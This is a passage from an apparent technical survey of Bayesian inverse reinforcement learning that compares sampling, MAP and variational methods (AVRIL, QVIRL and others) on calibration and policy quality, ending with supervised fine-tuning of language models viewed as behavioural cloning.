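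Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects, in which being near one colour was good if a second colour was also near and bad otherwise. With 16 or more demonstrations, the learned rewards consistently led to policies as good as those for the true reward. In a driving simulator, the task was to drive as fast as possible but slow down near police vehicles. With discrete features, GPIRL did only slightly better than earlier methods on the roads used for training but much better on new ones, which suggests that the earlier methods had fitted the behaviour with the wrong features. Levine and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when good linear features are available.

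A Gaussian process also gives a variance for the reward at each state, but GPIRL uses only the mean. Levine and colleagues suggest using the variance to avoid states with uncertain rewards or to ask the expert for demonstrations in those states.

### Learning β and the prior

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim returned to sampling to handle demonstrations that may come from several experts with different goals, for which one reward is not enough. They used the gradient of the posterior to guide the sampler. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) builds directly on this model and runs the sampling in parallel.

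Their 2015 hierarchical model keeps the MAP estimate but no longer fixes $\beta$ or the reward prior in advance. It gives $\beta$ a gamma prior, which covers all positive values, and treats the mean and precision of each reward weight's Gaussian prior as unknown. Averaging over that mean and precision produces a prior with much heavier tails than a Gaussian. With Choi and Kim's settings, it is a Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. This prior penalizes a few large rewards less than a fixed Gaussian would. Gradient ascent then finds the most probable reward and $\beta$ together.

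With optimal experts in a gridworld, the hierarchical model lost significantly less value than MAP with $\beta$ fixed at 1. It had raised $\beta$ far above 1 because the data contained no mistakes. Choi and Kim also tested experts who chose at random among all actions within a set distance of the best. For every distance, the hierarchical model did better than both fixed-$\beta$ MAP and maximum-entropy IRL. None of the methods improved on experts who planned only a few steps ahead. These experts act well up to their planning horizon and randomly after it, which no single value of $\beta$ can describe.

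Choi and Kim also predicted the routes of 20 San Francisco taxis from 1,861 recorded trips over a network of 20,518 road segments. The hierarchical model was the most accurate, followed by fixed-$\beta$ MAP. Maximum-entropy IRL did worse than a simple rule that set each road feature's reward by how often drivers used it.

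## Variational inference for rewards: the AVRIL method

A MAP estimate is quick to compute but doesn't show the posterior's spread, while sampling recovers the spread slowly. Variational inference is a compromise that searches a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, for the member closest to the exact posterior. Like MAP inference, it uses optimisation, but the result is a distribution. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) point out in *Variational Inference* that a sampler approaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, whereas a variational method can only find the closest member of its family.

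Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), applies this idea to IRL with neural networks.

### The evidence lower bound

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the approximation $q(R)$ to the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R\mid D)\big) = E_q\big[\log q(R) - \log p(R\mid D)\big].$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute it directly, because it contains the unknown posterior. The way around this takes three steps:

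1. Use Bayes' rule to replace $\log p(R\mid D)$ with $\log p(D\mid R) + \log p(R) - \log p(D)$.
2. Take $\log p(D)$, the log evidence, out of the average, since it does not depend on $R$.
3. Rearrange the terms:

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{E_q\big[\log p(D\mid R)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R\mid D)\big).$$

The left side is the same for every $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) by some amount brings $q$ closer to the posterior by the same amount. Computing the ELBO requires only the likelihood and the prior. Its first term favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and its second term penalises moving away from the prior.

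The cart's nine candidate rewards and five observed actions are simple enough to check this by hand. The log evidence is −3.31, and the last two columns add up to it in every row:

| Distribution $q$ | Expected log-likelihood | Divergence from prior | ELBO | Divergence from posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the MAP reward, (−1, 1) | −2.56 | 2.20 | −4.76 | 1.45 |
| Prior | −4.08 | 0 | −4.08 | 0.77 |
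| Best with independent rewards | −2.99 | 0.39 | −3.38 | 0.07 |
| Exact posterior | −2.93 | 0.38 | −3.31 | 0 |

The MAP reward explains the actions best but has the lowest ELBO, because five actions do not justify so much certainty. In the third row, the corridor and dock rewards are independent. This distribution is close to the posterior but still gives the MAP reward too much probability, 32 per cent instead of 23.

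### Why the approximation is too certain

The KL divergence above averages over $q$, not over the posterior. As Blei and colleagues explain, this heavily penalises an approximation for putting probability where the posterior has little, but penalises it less for missing places where the posterior has a lot. In the cart example, the distribution that allows only the MAP reward rules out eight possible rewards, yet its divergence is only 1.45. The divergence in the other direction would be infinite, but minimising that divergence requires averages over the posterior, which the method is designed to avoid. Variational approximations therefore tend to be too narrow, and when a posterior has several separate peaks, an approximation with one peak often covers only one of them.

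The problem is worse when the parameters are correlated, as rewards usually are. The cart's behaviour leaves the overall level of the dock and corridor rewards open, so if one reward is higher than expected, the other probably is too. Suppose the posterior for the two rewards is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. A mean-field approximation treats them as independent Gaussians with some variance $v$. With the correct means, its divergence from the posterior is

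$$\frac{v}{1-\rho^2} - 1 - \log v + \tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $v = 1-\rho^2 = 0.19$. The approximation has the right means but a variance of 0.19 instead of 1, so its 95 per cent interval for either reward contains only 61 per cent of the posterior probability. The dock reward would also have a variance of 0.19 if the corridor reward were known. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, show that for Gaussians of any dimension, the mean-field variance of each parameter equals its variance given all the others.

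| Variance of | Exact posterior | Mean-field | Independent, correct variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reward | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Dock minus corridor | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Dock plus corridor | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |

The mean-field variance is ten times too small for the sum of the rewards, which cannot be inferred from the behaviour. It is almost twice as large as it should be for the difference, which determines what the cart should do.

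As the last column shows, correcting the individual variances makes the difference look ten times more uncertain than it is. Margossian and colleagues prove that when the exact parameters are correlated, an independent approximation can match at most one of three measures: the variances, the precisions (the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix) or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures overall spread. A family that includes correlations avoids this limit but is harder to optimise.

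### Removing the planning loop

With the Boltzmann likelihood, the first part of the ELBO depends on the Q-values of every reward drawn from the approximation $q_\phi$, which has parameters $\phi$. Gradient ascent on $\phi$ requires knowing how those Q-values change with the reward. Choi and Kim could compute this by inverting a matrix because their problems had few states and known transitions. In a large problem, each sampled reward would need its own deep Q-network, which can take hours to train, and the gradient would have to pass back through the whole training run.

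Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had a further constraint. They wanted to learn from medical records, where doctors' past decisions are available but nobody can try out a half-trained policy on patients. AVRIL therefore trains two networks together on the recorded data:

- The reward network takes a state, and optionally an action, and returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution for the reward there.
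- The Q-network $Q_\theta$ returns a Q-value for each action, and the Boltzmann formula turns these values into a policy.

The link between them is the temporal-difference (TD) error. For a recorded step from state $s$ and action $a$ to the next state $s'$ and action $a'$, it is

$$\delta = Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma\,Q_\theta(s',a').$$

This is the reward that the Q-values imply for the step. ValueWalk uses nearly the same subtraction, but with the best next action instead of the recorded one and an average over possible next states. Chan and van der Schaar require $\delta$ to be sufficiently probable under the reward network's distribution, and then turn this requirement into a penalty with weight $\lambda$. The objective to maximise is

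$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in D}\Big[\log\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\big) + \lambda\log q_\phi(\delta)\Big].$$

The first term is high when the Q-network predicts the demonstrated action. On its own, it would be behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to copy the expert. The second term keeps the reward distribution near the prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The third is low when the Q-network implies a reward that is improbable under the reward network's distribution.

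Suppose the Q-network assigns 10 to staying at the dock and 9.1 to leaving, and the recorded cart stays for two steps in a row. The implied reward is $10 - 0.9\times 10 = 1$. If the reward network outputs a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, then with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ the three terms are −0.34, −0.44 and −0.36. Raising the reward network's mean towards 1 improves the third term but worsens the second. Lowering both of the Q-network's dock values by 5 also improves the third term, because it reduces the implied reward to 0.5, and it leaves the predicted actions unchanged. Each gradient step updates both networks together.

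This procedure does not require solving a planning problem, running a simulator or knowing the transition probabilities, because each record already includes the next state and action. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that training is faster than MCMC by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples MCMC would need. Text data contains the same kind of records, and *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts the objective to language models, as a later section explains.

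### What the shortcuts change

The ELBO uses the likelihood of the expert's actions under rewards drawn from $q_\phi$. AVRIL's objective computes this likelihood from the Q-network instead, and the reward distribution is connected to the actions only through the TD penalty. The objective is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the evidence, and maximising it does not necessarily bring $q_\phi$ closer to the posterior.

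The main reason is that AVRIL keeps a single Q-function. Chan and van der Schaar call this step "theoretically suspect", because each Q-function belongs to one reward and cannot represent a whole distribution of them. They intend the Q-network to represent a policy for the expected reward. Bajgar and colleagues observed in their ValueWalk experiments that tying the rewards to one Q-function greatly reduces their variance. Using a single Q-function also leaves AVRIL without a measure of uncertainty about which action is best, which is needed to act cautiously or to choose useful questions for the expert. In later gridworld tests, Bajgar and colleagues obtained this measure by sampling rewards from AVRIL's distribution and solving the planning problem for each sample, but this requires the computation that AVRIL was designed to avoid.

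The TD penalty is also only a soft substitute for the Bellman equation, and its weight affects the reported uncertainty directly. Take a recorded step with an implied reward of 0, and let the reward network choose any mean and variance for it. The second and third terms of the objective are then highest at a mean of 0 and a variance of

$$\sigma^2 = 1-\lambda.$$

A weight of $\lambda = 0.2$ gives a variance of 0.8, and a weight of 0.5 gives a variance of 0.5, regardless of how strong the evidence about the reward is. At a weight of 1 or more, the variance shrinks to zero. If an implementation applies $k$ TD penalties to a reward for every prior term, the variance is $1-k\lambda$ and reaches zero at $\lambda = 1/k$, so the same $\lambda$ can have very different effects in two implementations.

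Bajgar and colleagues saw this sensitivity in a three-by-three grid, using a version of AVRIL that knew the transition probabilities. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to below 0.001 in eight of the nine states, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. They also note that Chan and van der Schaar give no guidance on choosing the weight. (The next section covers their measurements of AVRIL's error against sampled posteriors.)

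AVRIL's prior also resolves part of the ambiguity in the reward by favouring implied rewards near zero. Chan and van der Schaar prove that if the mean reward equals the implied reward, the prior term adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\delta^2$ for each step. They present this as an advantage, since earlier imitation methods had improved their policies by pushing implied rewards towards zero. But suppose the recorded cart always takes the better action. A Q-network can assign 0 to moving to the dock and to staying there, and −0.9 to the alternatives. It then predicts the same action probabilities as the true Q-values, and every recorded step has an implied reward of 0. AVRIL's objective scores this solution higher than the true one, in which staying at the dock has a reward of 1. The zero-reward solution is a shaped version of the true reward, and an exact posterior would keep both. Real experts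 vary more, and when the data contain several actions for similar states, the TD errors constrain the Q-values more tightly.

Finally, the reward network outputs a separate Gaussian for each state or state-action pair. It cannot represent two uncertain rewards that are likely to be high or low together, which is the mean-field problem from the two-reward example. It also cannot represent a skewed posterior. The offline version has no data for updating rewards off the demonstrated path. Bajgar and colleagues argue that this gives up much of IRL's advantage over behavioural cloning, because an algorithm that has a model of the environment can infer something about states the expert avoided.

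### Control tasks and medical records

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on the three control tasks later used for ValueWalk. Each method received between 1 and 15 expert trajectories and no access to the simulator during training. To make the tasks harder, they kept only every twentieth recorded step, or every fifth in the spacecraft-landing task. They ran each learned policy for 300 episodes and repeated the procedure ten times with different trajectories. AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level within the 15 trajectories on all three tasks, though some methods designed only for offline imitation needed fewer.

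The main experiment used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, with each patient's condition and treatment recorded once a day. In one task, the policy decided whether to put the patient on a ventilator. In the other, it also decided whether to give antibiotics, for four possible actions. Chan and van der Schaar measured how well each policy predicted the doctors' decisions for patients outside the training data. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match, and AUC measures how well the policy's scores rank cases where doctors gave a treatment above cases where they did not:

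| Method | Ventilator, accuracy | Ventilator, AUC | Both treatments, accuracy | Both treatments, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.700 | 0.864 |
| ValueDICE (adversarial imitation) | 0.879 | 0.915 | 0.710 | 0.863 |
| RCAL (cloning with a penalty on implied rewards) | 0.870 | 0.916 | 0.702 | 0.865 |
| DSFN (offline max-margin IRL) | 0.869 | 0.905 | 0.683 | 0.856 |
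| Energy-based distribution matching | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.716 | 0.873 |
| AVRIL | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.884 |
| New policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.718 | 0.864 |

AVRIL clearly leads in the four-action task, where its accuracy is almost four percentage points above the next-best baseline's. In the ventilator task, its accuracy is less than one point higher, which is within the reported variation of the energy-based method, and that method has the better AUC. These scores measure agreement with doctors, not patient outcomes.

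For the last row, Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL's learned reward by treating it as the true one and training a new policy on it offline. In the four-action task, this policy kept about a third of AVRIL's gain in accuracy over behavioural cloning, and in the ventilator task it kept almost none. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the policy and reward together. The reward may be better than these figures suggest, because offline reinforcement learning on a learned reward introduces errors of its own.

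The learned rewards looked medically plausible. For an otherwise average patient, the reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below the intensive-care average. When Chan and van der Schaar restricted the reward to a weighted sum of measurements, blood pressure had the largest influence. Because the true reward is unknown here, they also tested AVRIL on a 10-by-10 grid in which only one corner had a reward. AVRIL's mean reward was highest in that corner, although two cells with no true reward had means of 0.8 and 0.5 on a scale where the corner had 1. As expected, the standard deviation was generally high in cells the expert rarely visited and low in cells it visited often. But the grid experiment did not compare AVRIL's results with the exact posterior, so it cannot show whether the standard deviations were the right size.

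### Adding other kinds of feedback

Variational inference is difficult with demonstrations because their likelihood depends on Q-values, but the likelihood of comparisons between trajectories does not. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to extend AVRIL to comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. The algorithm draws a reward for each step as $R = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, adds up the rewards along each trajectory and evaluates the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The gradient passes directly to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so for comparisons and ratings the sampled rewards do have to explain the data, as the ELBO requires.

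Demonstrations and stops still use a single Q-network, because the model assumes that a supervisor stops an agent when its actions have fallen too far short of the best available ones. In tests on several simulated tasks, Baur and colleagues found that combining types of feedback gave better results than using one type alone, and that the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment. They say the method needs no manual balancing between types of feedback, and each likelihood does enter the objective with the same weight. However, the divergence from the prior and the TD penalty have adjustable weights, so the user still has to choose a $\lambda$ that influences how certain the reward distribution appears.

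## How close variational posteriors come to sampled ones

AVRIL learns a single Q-function, so it cannot represent uncertainty about the Q-values. Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL) learns a distribution over Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it. Bajgar and colleagues compared both methods with ValueWalk, whose samples approach the exact posterior.

### A joint distribution over Q-values

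QVIRL treats the optimal Q-values of all state-action pairs as jointly Gaussian. For each pair, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a short vector $e$, called an embedding. The covariance of two Q-values is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q_i,Q_j) = \sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,k(e_i,e_j),$$

where the kernel $k$ is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

QVIRL needs the covariances because errors in Q-values tend to be positively correlated. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged, so demonstrations provide more information about the differences between actions than about the overall level. Suppose the cart's Q-values at the dock have means of 10 for staying and 9.1 for leaving, each with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.63 if their correlation is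 0.8, compared with 1.41 if they are independent.

### From Q-values to rewards

Like ValueWalk, QVIRL gets the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value. That value is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, and the maximum of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL therefore uses a 1961 approximation by Charles Clark, which replaces the maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For two actions, the mean is

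$$\mu_{\max} = \mu_1\Phi(\nu) + \mu_2\Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\varphi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\omega},$$

where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the difference, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. With more actions, QVIRL adds them one at a time and treats each intermediate maximum as Gaussian.

At the dock, the maximum has a mean of 10.02 and a standard deviation of 0.99. The mean is slightly above 10 because leaving might turn out to be the better action. Staying leads back to the dock, so the reward for staying has a mean of $10 - 0.9\times 10.02 = 0.98$. Its variance is

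$$\sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,V) + \gamma^2\sigma_V^2 = 1 - 1.77 + 0.79 = 0.02,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 0.15. Ignoring the covariance between the Q-value and the next state's value $V$ would give 1.34, nine times as much.

A simpler alternative approximates the next state's value with the value distribution of whichever action has the highest mean. Bajgar and colleagues recommend starting with this version when reimplementing QVIRL because it works almost as well. When the best action in the next state is uncertain, it underestimates that state's value and so overestimates the reward for reaching it.

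### Fitting the distribution to the demonstrations

The training objective rewards high probabilities for the demonstrated actions and penalises the KL divergence between the reward distribution and the prior. The probability of an action is its Boltzmann probability averaged over the uncertain Q-values. This average has no exact formula, so QVIRL uses the approximation

$$p(a\mid s) \approx \left[\sum_{a'}\exp\left(-\frac{\beta(\mu_a-\mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1+3\beta^2\omega_{aa'}^2/\pi^2}}\right)\right]^{-1},$$

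where $\omega_{aa'}^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two Q-values. Uncertainty makes the predictions less extreme. With $\beta = 1$, the cart stays at the dock with probability 71 per cent if the Q-values are known exactly, and 70 per cent with the uncertainty above. The formula came reasonably close to averages over 10,000 random draws in a test with two actions, though it was less accurate for weakly correlated Q-values.

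This objective differs slightly from the ELBO, which averages the log-probability over the distribution. QVIRL averages the probability and then takes the logarithm, so it barely penalises a wide distribution whose average prediction is right. Suppose an expert repeatedly makes a one-step choice between two rewards, each with a standard Gaussian prior, and takes the better one 71 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited data, the exact posterior concentrates on a gap of 0.9 between the rewards. QVIRL's objective is highest at a mean gap of 1.10 with a variance of 1.6, only a little below the prior's variance of 2. Its uncertainty may therefore remain too large when there are many demonstrations of the same choice, which the main comparison with ValueWalk does not test.

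### Calibration in 100 gridworlds

For the main comparison, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8-by-8 grids, drawing each state's reward from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. The expert, with $\beta = 2$, supplied five demonstrations of at most five steps. ValueWalk drew 5,000 posterior samples for each grid. The comparison used a modified version of AVRIL that used the transition probabilities. Its $\lambda$ was the value that had brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten other grids.

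| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log-density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

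The reward distance is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The policy distance is the share of probability that the two methods place on different actions.

QVIRL's intervals are as well calibrated as ValueWalk's, but this test is easy to pass because the true rewards came from the same prior that the methods used. The prior's own 90 per cent intervals would also contain 90 per cent of those rewards. The average log-density of the true rewards would be −2.52 under the prior, hardly worse than the −2.43 under ValueWalk, because 25 steps provide little information about most of the 64 states. AVRIL does much worse on both measures than the prior, which doesn't use the demonstrations at all.

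QVIRL's reward distribution is much closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's is, but its predicted policy still differs from ValueWalk's by about a fifth of the probability, only slightly less than AVRIL's does. QVIRL therefore does not reproduce the exact posterior, although its intervals contain the true value about as often as they should.

### Why AVRIL is too certain

AVRIL's intervals are too narrow because its TD penalty ties the rewards to one of the many Q-functions that fit the demonstrations. They are also centred in the wrong place because AVRIL favours a Q-function that implies rewards near zero.

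The penalty's weight $\lambda$ moves the reward distribution between the prior and a point estimate. When the implied reward is zero, the variance derived in the previous section is $1-k\lambda$ times the prior variance, where $k$ is the number of TD penalties per prior term.

This formula may explain why AVRIL was so sensitive to $\lambda$ in Bajgar and colleagues' three-by-three grid. At $\lambda = 0.2$, AVRIL's standard deviation was already below 0.2 in five states, where ValueWalk's samples had standard deviations between 40 and 64. The agent had five actions, so if the program counted the prior term once per state and the TD penalty once per action, $k = 5$ and the predicted variance reaches zero at exactly $\lambda = 0.2$. Tuning $\lambda$ can improve the posterior's average width, but it cannot make the width in each state depend on the evidence there.

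### Average and worst-case returns

Bajgar and colleagues then used each reward distribution to plan two policies. One maximised the average return over the distribution, and the other maximised the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return over the worst tenth of the rewards. The table scales returns so that a random policy earns 0 under the true reward and the best policy earns 100. The last two columns evaluate every policy on ValueWalk's samples, whichever method produced the policy.

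| Policy | True return | Average over posterior | Worst tenth of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Averages above 100 are possible because the scale comes from the true reward, not from the sampled ones.

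QVIRL's true return is about five points lower than ValueWalk's, and more than ten points lower in the worst tenth. Planning for the worst tenth raised QVIRL's score there by only 0.7 points, well within the standard error, and lowered its average by 17 points. Its distribution therefore seems less accurate in the tails than in the middle, as Bajgar and colleagues also conclude.

They also write that CVaR planning lowered every method's average return, but AVRIL's rose from 5.4 to 27.1. The policy planned for average return with AVRIL's reward distribution did worse than random under the true reward. This result tests the reward distribution, whereas AVRIL normally acts on its Q-network, which can predict the expert's actions well even when the rewards are wrong.

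The last row shows how much return a cautious apprentice gives up. The best policy for the true reward crosses states that the demonstrations never reached, but the apprentice avoids them because they are bad under many plausible rewards.

### Control tasks and Atari

ValueWalk is too slow to serve as a reference on larger problems, so for those Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods' policies and their predictions of the expert's actions. They used Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing task from earlier sections, and Highway, in which a car changes lanes and speed in traffic. QVIRL reached roughly the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behavioural cloning or IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a single Q-function. QVIRL's results also varied less between runs. With 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in Highway, every method reached the expert's level.

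For two Atari games, the methods learned from screen pixels and 20 demonstrations:

| Method | Pong, score | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL plays about as well as IQ-Learn and predicts held-out expert actions much better than the other methods. Part of this lead comes from averaging over uncertain Q-values, which makes its predictions less extreme, whereas the other methods use a single set of values. QVIRL's predictions are still poor, however. An Atari joystick allows at most 18 actions, and guessing uniformly among 18 gives a log-likelihood of −2.89 per action. If the table gives averages per action, every method did worse than guessing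 in Space Invaders. These results show that QVIRL scales to pixels, but not that it remains well calibrated at that scale.

The version for large problems also requires the user to make more choices. QVIRL learns about rewards only where it has data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from other sources, such as trial runs of the apprentice. They also give the divergence from the prior an adjustable weight, which the gridworld version doesn't need.

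### Choosing the next demonstration

A reward distribution can also show which demonstration to request next. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the starting state $s_0$ whose demonstration $\tau$ should reduce uncertainty about the reward the most:

$$\text{Reward-EIG}(s_0) = I(\tau; R\mid s_0, D).$$

This expected information gain (EIG) is high when plausible rewards predict different behaviour. If the cart's reward is equally likely to be $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$ and $\beta = 1$, one action by the expert supplies 0.13 bits on average. If the cart were stuck in a corner where neither action had any effect, the expert's choice would supply none.

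An earlier rule queries the expert where the expert's predicted actions are most random. It fails in such corners because the expert acts at random there, so the rule keeps repeating the same useless query. In a grid with a trap of this kind, this rule yielded nothing useful, while the information-based rules led to an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

If the aim is a good policy, some uncertainty about rewards doesn't matter. If an apprentice already avoids a hazard, learning exactly how bad the hazard is won't improve its policy. The PAC-EIG variant therefore targets information about which of the apprentice's choices lose a lot of value. An older alternative, ActiveVaR, queries the state from which the apprentice's loss could plausibly be largest.

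In a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting points, PAC-EIG weighted by how often the apprentice visits each state reached zero loss within 50 queries, ahead of Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR. When the agent could start anywhere in an 8-by-8 grid, the three methods performed about equally well. Bajgar and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the number of queries PAC-EIG needs, but it is very loose. The bound is about nine trillion queries for 100 states, five actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both tolerances at 0.1.

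These rules need uncertainty estimates that respond to new data. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried a variational method but found its estimates too unreliable, so it reran MCMC from scratch after every query. Similarly, AVRIL stopped improving after about ten queries in the QVIRL experiments that used Reward-EIG and up to 30 queries in the 8-by-8 grids. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk in the same experiments. If $\lambda$ largely determines AVRIL's uncertainty, a new demonstration does little to reduce that uncertainty, and the rule can keep choosing similar queries.

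In Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one demonstration, then chose further starting states from 100 candidates and received a ten-step demonstration from each state it chose. Choosing states with either Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR clearly outperformed choosing them at random.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Work per step | Largest problem shown | Calibration | Policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
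| PolicyWalk (sampling) | Check the policy and replan if needed | Car race, 3,150 states | Exact in the long run | Mean reward lost more value than MAP in 7 of 8 grid settings |
| ValueWalk (sampling) | Calculate rewards from Q-values, with a gradient | Lunar Lander, 8 measurements per state | 89% | 75 in the grids; near expert in control tasks |
| Choi and Kim's MAP | Follow a gradient and replan when the policy changes | Road network, 20,518 segments | None, single reward | Lost less value than the sampled mean in 7 of 8 grid settings |
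| AVRIL | Update two networks | Atari from pixels | 52% | −22 in the grids; expert level in control tasks |
| QVIRL | Update one network | Atari from pixels | 90% | 71 in the grids; expert level in control tasks |

The calibration figures are the shares of true rewards that fell inside 90 per cent intervals in the 8-by-8 grids, and the grid scores are the true returns from planning with the average reward. In Bajgar and colleagues' ValueWalk experiments, AVRIL took minutes on the control tasks and ValueWalk took hours. QVIRL took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for everything except Atari, which took up to seven hours on a graphics card. The machines and tasks differed, so only the large differences in time are meaningful.

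ValueWalk and QVIRL share most of their authors, who also adapted AVRIL for the comparison. The gridworlds also suited QVIRL, because the rewards had a Gaussian prior and every method was given the correct $\beta$. None of these tests used a language model. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* builds on AVRIL, so AVRIL's poor calibration in these tests is a reason to check the newer method's uncertainty estimates before relying on them.

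### Decisions that depend on the posterior's shape

By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, only the mean reward matters when the goal is the highest average return in a known environment. QVIRL's mean is accurate enough to bring it close to ValueWalk in the grids. A faster method with the wrong spread would also be adequate if its mean were right, but AVRIL's mean was wrong.

A cautious policy depends on the posterior's spread. In one of Bajgar and colleagues' small grids, an apprentice could cross a tile with an unknown reward or take a longer route around it. Under QVIRL's mean reward, crossing was worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. Planning with the mean minus two standard deviations lowered the value of crossing to 2.7, and the apprentice took the detour. If QVIRL's standard deviation had been half as large, crossing would have been worth about 5.3, and the apprentice would have crossed.

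Predictions about a changed environment also depend on how the rewards vary together. In the three-by-three grid from the ValueWalk paper, almost every sample gave the obstacle a lower reward than the two tiles below it, because the expert had gone around it. The samples had a sharp boundary there. A Gaussian has no sharp boundary, so even with the right mean and covariance it gives some probability to rewards that the demonstrations practically rule out.

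The spread of a reward posterior measures uncertainty about the reward, not how variable the reward is. Wu, Zhao and Wu (*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) tested a five-by-five grid with two goals, one of which gave a random reward. Their demonstrator disliked risk and chose the reliable goal in nine out of ten episodes. A Bayesian IRL baseline recovered the average rewards reasonably well but missed the variance of the random one. Better sampling would not have helped, because under the Boltzmann model the expert's actions depend only on expected rewards. Wu and colleagues recovered the variance by modeling the expert as sensitive to risk.

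## Single-reward methods for language models

Developers of language models seldom compute a posterior over rewards. They train on demonstrations or comparisons and keep one reward, or no explicit reward. Viewing these standard methods within the IRL framework, where they still fit, shows what a single reward leaves out.

### Supervised fine-tuning as behavioural cloning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of demonstrated responses. For prompts $x$ and responses $y$ in a dataset $D$, it maximises

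$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. It is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to the model's. That divergence averages over the demonstrator's responses, so it heavily penalises a model that gives any of them very low probability. A model that cannot match the distribution exactly tends to spread its probability too widely.

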